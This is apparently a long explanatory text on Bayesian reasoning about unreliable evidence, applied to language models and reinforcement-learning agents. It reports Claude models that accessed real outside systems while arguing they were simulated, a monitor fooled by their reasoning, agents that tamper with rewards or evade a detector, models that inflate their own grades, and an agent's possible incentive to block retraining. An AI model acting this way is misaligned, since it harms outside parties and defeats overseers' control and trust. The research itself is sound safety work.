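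$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.35}{0.9 \times 0.35 + 0.8 \times 0.65} \approx 0.38$$

The review raised the probability by 3 percentage points. A judge that reads a neat patch and reports a 73% chance of success has treated the neatness as strong evidence, even though the same model can produce an equally neat patch that fails.

The agent's own tests have the same problem. *FeatureArc* (2026) found that when agents finished a stage and their own tests passed, the hidden tests passed only 53% of the time, or 25% if the previous stage had failed. In comparisons within the same stage of the same task, the hidden tests passed 53% of the time when the agent's tests had passed and 48% when they had failed.

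Even a very short message from outside helped more than another review. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, in which each request built on the code left by the previous one. On average, the agents finished 51% of the chains with everything working. This rose to 59% when they received a "verification failed" message after each failed request and had one chance to fix the failure. Restarting on the same code without the message didn't help.

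More specific feedback worked better. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rejections without explanation. The outside check didn't need to be perfect. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions, the share of finished work fell by at most 2 percentage points.

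## Language models that must judge how far to trust their inputs

A language model gets nearly all its information about a task as text, including messages such as "verification failed". Its inputs are the user's request, the results returned by its tools, and descriptions of its situation, and any of them can be wrong. Sometimes the input also includes information about how reliable another part of it is, such as a statement that a source is right 60% of the time. That figure plays the same role as the corridor detector's tested reliability, except that the model has to trust whoever supplied it.

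### What a stated accuracy should do

Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives 40% to A, 30% to B, 20% to C and 10% to D. A source then picks B. The source is right with probability $r$, and when it is wrong it picks each of the three wrong options equally often. If B is correct, the source picks it with probability $r$. If another option is correct, the source picks B with probability $(1-r)/3$. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds on B by

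$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

If the source is right 90% of the time, the factor is 27, and the probability of B rises from 30% to 92%. If it is right 25% of the time, the factor is 1 and B stays at 30%, because 25% accuracy matches chance on a four-option question. If it is right 5% of the time, B falls to 6%. A source that is always wrong rules B out, and A rises to 57%, C to 29% and D to 14%. In each case, the other three options keep their proportions to one another.

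### Following a source that is always wrong

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested how far two small open models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, trusted hints about exam questions. For each model, they used 200 questions and hinted at one option per question, whether or not it was correct. They chose the options so that the probabilities the model gave them without a hint were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1. They then told the model that an independent predictor with a stated accuracy had chosen the option, and that the predictor's errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers sampled 200 answers to each question at each stated accuracy.

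The table shows how often the models chose the hinted option. The Bayesian column is an approximation that assumes perfectly even starting probabilities.

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 73% | 79% |
| 5% | 22% | 71% | 84% |
| 25% | 50% | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| 75% | 82% | 73% | 90% |
| 95% | 94% | 75% | 94% |
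| 100% | 100% | 78% | 96% |

Gemma and Qwen both moved strongly towards the hinted answer even when the predictor was no better than chance or always wrong. When the stated accuracy was 25%, Gemma's average shift matched what Bayes' rule prescribes for a predictor that is right 62% of the time, and Qwen's matched one that is right 83% of the time. Gemma hardly used the stated accuracy, so it gave too much weight to bad predictors and too little to good ones. Qwen's average shift was almost exactly right at a stated accuracy of 95%, so a test that used only reliable predictors would have made it look well calibrated.

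The models could move away from an answer when the prompt was more direct. When it said that a professor thought the answer was "not (X)", both models became much less likely to choose X. An always-wrong predictor that picks X gives the same information, so the models apparently failed to work out that an accuracy of zero rules out the predictor's choice.

The Bayesian figures assume that the model accepts the description of the source. A reader might reasonably doubt a stated accuracy of 25%, since nobody would quote a useless predictor. That doubt is a weaker justification for following the hint when the stated accuracy is 0%, and weaker still in another of Guo and colleagues' prompts, which attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". That hint still raised the odds on the hinted answer by a factor of about 1.6 on average. The opinion of the user's dog raised them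 by a factor of 8 to 11, which would be appropriate for a source that was right roughly three-quarters of the time. When the researchers placed hints in a passage supposedly retrieved from a website, a warning not to rely on the passage only halved the shift in log-odds.

Language models may give weight to uninformative sources because their training rewarded agreement. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial task with one informative source and one useless one, and it learned to rely on the first and disregard the second. They then rewarded it equally for following either source. Afterwards the useless source changed its answers substantially, though still less than the informative one did. This shows that such rewards can produce the effect, but Guo and colleagues could not check whether they had done so in real language models, because they had no access to those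 models' training histories. They also tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, because each measurement required hundreds of sampled answers. The size of the effect in frontier models is therefore unknown.

### Instructions that may be wrong

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested language models on tasks where they had to predict the next number. Each task had a hidden mean, and the prompt listed a few example numbers scattered around it with a standard deviation of 60. Some prompts also described the task, for instance by stating that the hidden mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. Larger models did much better than smaller ones.

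A Bayesian predictor gives such a description as much weight as $(60/10)^2 = 36$ examples. To estimate how much weight a language model gave it, Nguyen and colleagues measured how many extra examples would have reduced the model's error by the same amount as the description did. By this measure, the description was worth 34.6 examples to the Bayesian predictor. The five models tested without step-by-step reasoning each got less than a third of that value from it. With reasoning, four of six models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B) had typical errors within 0.3 of the Bayesian predictor's, which was about 9.4.

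The models might have done well only because the descriptions were accurate. To check, the researchers kept the same descriptions but gave the standard deviation as 30 instead of 10. The description's value fell to 13.7 examples for the Bayesian predictor and to between 11 and 14 for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, so these models were using the stated standard deviation.

In the reliability test, the prompt added that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. Suppose the description implies a mean of 510, but two examples average 700. If the description were right, the average of two examples would usually fall within about 90 of 510. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the description is right falls from 90% to less than 1%, so the prediction should move close to 700.

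This 10% doubt cut the description's value to the Bayesian predictor from 34.6 examples to 5.0. Nearly all of the remaining value came from checking the description against the examples, since a predictor that stayed 90% confident in the description whatever the examples showed would have gained only 0.3 examples' worth. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the Bayesian predictor, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained about two-thirds as much. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 gained only about one example's worth.

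Reasoning alone isn't enough, because Guo and colleagues' models also reasoned before they answered. But those models were much smaller, and they had to work out what a wrong source implied, while Nguyen and colleagues' prompt stated what would follow if the description was wrong. Either difference could explain Nguyen and colleagues' better results.

Nguyen and colleagues also show mathematically why a possibly wrong instruction needs something to check it against. In a version of the task with five unknown quantities, they made the description of each quantity ten times as precise. Before the model saw any examples, this raised the description's value from that of 5.9 examples to that of about 106 if the description was certainly right, but only from 4.1 to 4.7 if it had a 10% chance of being about the wrong task. After 100 examples, the more precise version of this doubtful description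 was worth 83.5 more examples, because the examples could show whether it applied. A long, detailed system prompt that may be out of date is similarly limited until the model sees some data.

### How much evidence stands behind a belief

A model can also hold the right probability but change it too much or too little when new evidence arrives. Suppose one person has seen 1 head in 2 tosses of an unfamiliar coin and another has seen 32 in 64. Both should expect heads with probability 50%. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the first person should move to 70% and the second only to 55%.

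Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much weight nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters gave to an existing belief when new evidence arrived. They presented 64 coin tosses either as the full sequence or as a summary of the counts, which a Bayesian would treat as the same evidence. They then added new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many observations the old belief was worth, which should have been 64. Without reasoning, the models treated the full sequence as worth 20 to 53 observations and the summary as worth 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

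For six of the models, the researchers also matched cases in which the sequence and the summary had led to almost the same estimate of the probability that the next toss would be heads. They then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the sequence, while in a fifth the estimate based on the sequence moved 2.5 times as far. In Qwen3-32B, the sixth, both moved by the same amount. But when the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses instead, Qwen3-32B gave the summary five times the weight of the sequence.

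Agents that condense their own history to save space can give their notes too much or too little weight. Suppose an agent has noted that a detector was right about 90% of the time in 64 tests, and only half of the detector's next 16 readings are right. The agent should lower its estimate of the detector's accuracy to about 82%. If it counts the note as only 9 observations, the estimate falls to about 64%, and if it counts the note as 151, the estimate falls to about 86%. Li and colleagues point out that no fixed correction would repair the error, since it can go either way.

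Writing out the counts corrected the difference in weight between summaries and sequences of observations. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the sequence.

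Li and colleagues also gave the models a source that stated the coin's probability of heads and had been accurate in either 95% or 55% of its earlier reports. A Bayesian would discount the less accurate source from the start and abandon its figure if the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models, only Qwen3-32B did both.

Models can also judge a source from its record without being given a percentage. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models read a log of river-level forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The counting formula used for the corridor detector would put their reliabilities at 86% and 50%, a difference of 36 percentage points. The models' confidence in a new forecast was 15.5 to 41.1 points higher when it came from the better forecaster. Most of them extended this trust to the villager's natural explanations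 of local events, such as goat pens causing a fever, but barely to explanations involving spirits. No formula determines how much a record in one subject should count in another, and tests in one set of corridors may likewise not apply to the next.

Training can bring models closer to Bayesian behaviour. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences it has to infer from earlier choices. A version trained on the user's actual choices agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant 69% of the time, compared with 84% for a version trained to copy the assistant's recommendations, including the mistaken ones. This is probably because the user's next choice often can't be predicted from the evidence so far, while the assistant's recommendation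 always reflects that evidence.

### Models told that their surroundings were simulated

In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, each with a different model. The prompts described a fictional exercise and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

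Each model therefore had a stated premise and more and more observations that contradicted it. Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model argued that the internet they could reach was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated the outside systems as part of the exercise, but did not argue that they were simulated.

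Believing the premise at first was reasonable, since it came from the people running the test and is usually true of such tests. But it makes some kinds of simulation much more likely than others. Suppose that, given the prompt, a model assigns 98.99% to a small closed exercise, 1% to a configuration error that exposes the real internet, and 0.01% to a simulated copy of the whole internet. Once the model sees something a small exercise could not contain, only the last two explanations remain, and the real internet is 100 times as likely as the copy. These figures are invented, but a complete copy of the internet is surely much rarer than a configuration error. The research model nevertheless concluded that it was in such a copy. Mythos 5 described what it had found as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment."

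A complete enough copy of the internet would produce the same observations as the real one, so further observations might never distinguish the two. This is the same identifiability problem as with the fuel gauge that reads one mark too high. Which explanation is more probable then depends on how likely each was before the observations. The models started with the likely explanation that they were in a small simulated exercise, then enlarged the supposed simulation to fit each new observation. This made the explanation far less likely, but they kept giving it the same high probability.

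To measure how context affected the models' judgments of the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of each model the same observations one at a time, without the task's history, and asked whether each observation came from a real or a simulated system.

| | Judged real during the incident | Judged real when shown singly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

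The gap for Mythos 5 is partly due to the method, because nobody asked it the question during the incident and it didn't address it in 27% of cases. But in another 72%, it described the observation as part of the simulation. The research model's figures cover a period when it was deliberately testing whether the internet was real, and some of the evidence, such as replies that seemed too fast, did favour a simulation.

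A model with a strong prior that a system is simulated can reasonably still believe this after seeing some evidence that the system is real, but that evidence should make it less confident. If the model interprets each observation by assuming the system is simulated, and then counts the observation as evidence for that assumption, it repeats Roxanne's mistake with her fuel gauge. HAKUTO-R's software made a less serious error, because it discarded the readings that contradicted its estimate but didn't count them as support for it.

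### From the belief to the action

Even a small chance that the systems were real should have mattered. If harming a real system is 100 times as bad as abandoning an exercise, a model should go ahead only when the chance that the system is real is below about 1%. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated that chance at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, without new evidence about the system. Among cases where it had acknowledged some possibility of real harm, this kind of question led it to claim certainty that everything was simulated in 56%, and to stop or limit its actions in only 7%.

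Anthropic also replayed parts of the record with altered evidence. At one decision point, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when the signs of a real system were stronger. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from taking its original course. So part of the failure was in how the model acted on its belief, as with the language model that walked in directions it had correctly reported as blocked.

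The position of a message also mattered. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighed the earlier reminder, even though it was still true.

Whether Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system depended on its assumption about permission. Further signs that the company was real made almost no difference: it interacted with the system in about 69% of replays without them and 67% with them. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly limited to reading, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. A test that measured only whether Opus 4.7 knew what was real would have missed its error about permission.

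### Anthropic's judgement

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to misalignment in the form of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

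Anthropic calls the incidents serious and is most concerned about Mythos 5. The company found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task, and it doesn't consider this a new kind of misalignment. Tools for reading the models' internal activity provided some evidence of doubts that Mythos 5 never expressed, but Anthropic considers that evidence weak. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

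The evidence for bias is stronger than the evidence for any claim about what the models privately believed. Copies of the same model interpreted the observations differently without the context, so the information was usable. Pressure to finish the task seems to have contributed. The research model's assigned target had shut down, and in replays where Anthropic gave the model an approved way to end a broken task, it always used it within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

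Anthropic has not found a single root cause. It suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because this was true in many of their training environments, which would be another case of the training mix acting as a prior. Anthropic also now considers it a mistake to have trained Mythos 5 without some of the exercises that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. A version trained with a broader set of these exercises scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

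In a simulated replication, Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for the older Mythos 5. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a safe test of whether a model mistakes the real world for a simulation must be run in a simulation.

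The false premise also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, a language model that reviews what other models have done. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it read the model's reasoning and accepted its claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

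## An agent whose reward signal may be corrupted

In some autonomous systems, a sensor measures success itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward after each action, and training favours actions that lead to a high total. If an error makes the reward too high in some situation, the agent will learn to seek that situation.

In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring highly while losing every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) discusses this case and an invented one, in which a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper treats software bugs, badly chosen scores and sensor faults as a single problem of reward corruption.

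### True and observed reward

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, extends the kind of model that the delivery truck used for planning. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers intended. The agent receives only the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr)$$

The corruption function $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged in most states, but in the shower it turns any true reward into 1. A corrupt state gives the same wrong reading on every visit, so averaging more readings doesn't remove the error.

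Regret measures how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy for its environment would. If the robot could earn 0.9 per step by cleaning but stands in the shower for a true reward of 0, its regret is 0.9 per step. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the environments the agent might be in.

### The same readings from opposite rewards

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

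The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent receives identical readings in both environments, so it behaves identically. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

Suppose the robot's reward sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and either both readings are right or both are reversed. A robot that spends a share $p$ of its time in the shower has a regret of $1-p$ per step in the first case and $p$ in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least one half. It can achieve one half by choosing the room with a coin toss. More experience can't improve on that, because the readings are the same in both cases. The swarm robots had the same identifiability problem when they counted black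 tiles.

The theorem allows for every reading to be reversed, which few engineers would consider plausible for their own robot. In practice, a designer has to assume something about how observed rewards relate to true ones, much as the swarm's designers had to supply each sensor's initial accuracy.

### Why a Bayesian agent can still fail

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that at most $q$ states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that high rewards are common, so that at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

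"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" considers two Bayesian agents. One maximizes the expected observed reward. The other maximizes the expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, so it would avoid a state where the observed reward was probably corrupt. Both agents can still have nearly the highest possible regret.

Their proof uses six states, whose observed rewards are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. At most two of the states are corrupt. If most readings are right under the second agent's prior, it will settle in state 6, as the first agent does. But states 6 and 1 may be the corrupt ones, with true rewards of 1/6 and 1. The agent then earns 1/6 per step indefinitely, when it could have earned 1 in the state that looked worst. Its regret is 5/6 per step, and with 100 states it would be 0.99. If its prior made it more suspicious, the agent might choose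 state 5 instead, but then state 5 could be corrupt.

This is a worst-case result. The second agent does as well as any agent could when averaged over its own prior, so it is a good choice if the prior is accurate. The worst case still matters because an agent that seeks high readings also seeks errors that produce them. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and has the highest observed reward. An engineer who tested states at random would find the reward sensor 99.9% reliable, but an agent that went to the highest reading would always end up in the one state where the sensor is wrong.

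### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it cannot check a corrupt reward against another source. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether it should stand in the shower.

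They prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. At most $q$ of those states can give a wrong reward, so the majority is always right. In the six-state example, $q$ is 2, so the agent needs to observe each reward from five states. When either condition holds, the second Bayesian agent's average regret falls towards zero. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each reward from only one state, which is enough only if that state can't be corrupt.

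The theorem assumes that an error depends on where the agent receives the information. A supervisor who wrongly believed that robots should stand in showers would give the same wrong answer in every room, so the majority vote would be wrong too. Asking that supervisor in five rooms would provide no more protection than the Airbus's two frozen sensors did.

Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations could meet the condition if the agent received them in a known safe laboratory. Stories about what people value could also meet it, because an agent can hear them in many places. Watching what people do is less dependable. In one of their examples, a robot in room 2 always sees a person trying to stay there. The person may like room 2 but manage to stay only half the time. Or the person may be trying to leave, and succeeding half the time, while the robot misreads the attempts.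 Both explanations predict the same observations. If the robot considers the second explanation less likely, it will stay in room 2 even when the person prefers room 1.

### Choosing at random among good options

The second remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra information. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it crashes the market. A quantilising agent chooses at random among options that score well instead of pursuing the highest score.

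In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. If $N$ states pass the threshold, its average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{N}\right)$$

A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer uncorrupted states. If high rewards are as common as assumed above and there are $|S|$ states, the best threshold is $1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which guarantees an average true reward of at least $(1-\sqrt{q/|S|})^2$. With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is 0.968 and at least 32 states pass. The chance of picking the corrupt one is then at most about 3%, and the average true reward is at least 0.94. If a quarter of the states are corrupt, the guarantee falls to 0.25. The method helps when uncorrupted states with high rewards greatly outnumber corrupt states.

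Adding random actions to an ordinary agent isn't enough. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to the same corrupt state, with an observed reward of 1, while the remaining action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just below 1. A random action will nearly always lead to the corrupt state, but an agent that chooses at random between the two states will choose the uncorrupted one half the time.

Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and the softmax version chooses actions more randomly.

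| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, $\delta$ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, $\delta$ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, $\delta$ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's average observed reward was about 0.92 in all three settings, so it appeared successful by its own records. With four goal tiles and $\delta$ = 0.8, five tiles pass the threshold, which guarantees an average true reward of 0.64, and the quantilising agent did better than that. With one goal tile, an even choice between that tile and the corrupt one should average 0.45, but the quantilising agents all did worse, and the paper doesn't explain why. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there. The average might therefore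 be a poor guide for an operator who can run a mission only once.

The simple version needs an agent that can visit every state and stay in one. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for agents that have to keep moving, but its guarantee is often much weaker, and they call this version unsuitable for practical use.

### Rewards that don't fit their surroundings

An agent may be able to detect corrupt rewards without outside observers if true rewards change gradually from one state to the next. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. Its algorithm marks states as corrupt, starting with those that break this rule most, until no violations remain among the other states.

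In one test grid, a corner tile has an observed reward of 11, while a tile one step away has 7. The corner's true reward must be between 6 and 8. The algorithm marks the corner as corrupt and substitutes the lower limit, 6, which happens to be the true value. On two such grids, an ordinary agent collected a true reward of 48. The agent with the algorithm collected 64, as much as one that received the true rewards, although it took about twice as many training episodes.

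The method depends on knowing how quickly true rewards can change. HAKUTO-R's software was built on a similar assumption about altitude, and it rejected a correct reading when the lander passed over a sharp drop in the ground. This algorithm would also treat a rare but real opportunity for high reward as suspect.

### Agents that can rewrite their observations

So far the corrupt states have been fixed features of the environment. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an agent that can create the false readings itself. Its "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents would use one.

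| What the agent maximizes | Would it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set the reward it receives to 1 |
| Reaching a goal | Yes | It can produce observations that show the goal reached |
| Correct predictions | Yes | It can produce observations that are easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | Not consistently | It learns little from observations it has written itself |

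Let $P$ be the probability the reward-maximizing agent assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ its expected reward without using it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which assumes the maximum reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore try to use the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, and may do so sooner. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, that threshold is two thirds.

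This agent may correctly assign zero probability to its reward reading being true and still use the box, because it maximizes the reading rather than the true reward. A better estimate of sensor reliability would not change its behaviour. The Bayesian agent stuck in state 6, by contrast, was trying to maximize true reward but couldn't tell which readings were wrong.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's code. They argue that, in a simple case, a reward-maximizing agent has the same best strategy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged, because it can get the maximum reward for as long as its code survives. It can use the delusion box to falsify only its reward, leaving its other observations intact so that it can watch for threats. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to falsify those observations, so they can't see the real environment while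 using the box.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But such an agent avoids false reports of success largely because it has no practical mission. It has no particular reason to deliver a parcel or clean a house, for example.

### Objections to the idealized agents

These four agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and couldn't run on any real computer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that AIXI is outside its environment, with fixed channels for observations and actions. A real robot is a small part of its environment, so it can't store an accurate model of everything around it. The possibilities it considers may therefore not include the true environment, and without it many of the guarantees of Bayesian reasoning no longer hold. Ring and Orseau put the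 agent's code inside the environment, but a computer with unlimited power outside the environment still runs it.

The 2017 theorems assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent's actions can't change the corruption function. Everitt and colleagues list removing each assumption as an open problem, and give the delusion box as an example of an agent changing the corruption function.

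Another response is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, not directly from its observations. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this proposal to Bill Hibbard. In their example, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Doing so increases a reward based on the latest image, but not one based on where the agent believes the diamonds are, because its beliefs can take account of how the pictures got there.

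Computing reward from an agent's belief state works only if the reward program interprets that state correctly and some observations reveal real progress. Retraining can change what the numbers in a belief state mean. If (0.9, 0.1) used to mean 90% confidence in success and now means 90% confidence in failure, the same reward program will encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this change may have an incentive to prevent the retraining.

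*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the approach needs an accurate model of the environment, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler failures anyway. For example, someone who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself. This is a fair defence against the charge of self-deception, but it doesn't help the agent in state 6, whose reward already depended on its mistaken beliefs about the true reward.

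### Training with feedback that the agent can alter

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned decoupled feedback into a practical training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only the rating.

Suppose the supervisor rates collecting an apple 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. If the agent always gets a rating for the action it has just taken, tampering scores 10 and collecting scores 1. Now suppose the agent tampers on half its steps and instead gets ratings for independently chosen actions. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to both ratings, so collecting averages 6 and tampering averages 5. The difference between them is still the true difference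 of 1, so training favours collecting.

The researchers tested this in a simulated room where the agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor encoded the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
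| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Ratings of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the switch to ratings. A rating covers an action's long-term consequences, so the agent learns to maximize only the next rating and has no incentive to look for the blocks. Drawing the rated action independently then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. In a version based on Q-learning, the same step cut it from 26% to 12%. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment assumed a very good supervisor.

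The detector had caught every episode with tampering when the researchers tested it on a separate agent. But an agent that was trained against the detector, and so gained from its errors, learned to move the blocks a little at a time and evaded detection in 46% of episodes.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if tampering raises all ratings by the same amount. It fails if an action can raise only its own rating, for example by persuading the supervisor that the action is good. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, but suspect the method would often work without it.

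### Models that grade their own work

A language model that sets its own reward has a simple form of delusion box. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model graded each of its answers from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded its answers, but its reward came from an outside score.

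When Llama's reward for summaries was its own grade, that reward rose to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed near 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, its outside score was about 0.20. The average gap between self-grade and outside score on summaries was 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it was not. The 0.55 gap may overstate Llama's overconfidence, because the outside score measures overlap with a reference summary, and a decent summary can use different words. That problem affects both conditions, so the difference between the gaps is better evidence that the reward inflated the grades. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, self-rewarded grades were only about 0.20 too high. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and exaggerate its performance at the same time.

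Hathidara's Brier reward didn't create this incentive because it depended on the actual outcome. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might still inflate their grades to influence decisions such as whether a company deploys them, though they didn't test this.

A small incentive of that kind would distort an otherwise honest score. Suppose an agent with a true chance of success $p$ receives the Brier reward plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times its stated confidence $c$. Leaving out the terms that don't depend on $c$, its average reward is

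$$-(c-p)^2 + \lambda c$$

which is highest at $c = p + \lambda/2$, up to the maximum of 1. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, an agent with a 30% chance of success would state 40%. An operator with a record of past outcomes could find this error and subtract the ten points. With $\lambda$ = 2, the agent would state 100% for every mission, and no correction could then recover which missions were likely to fail.
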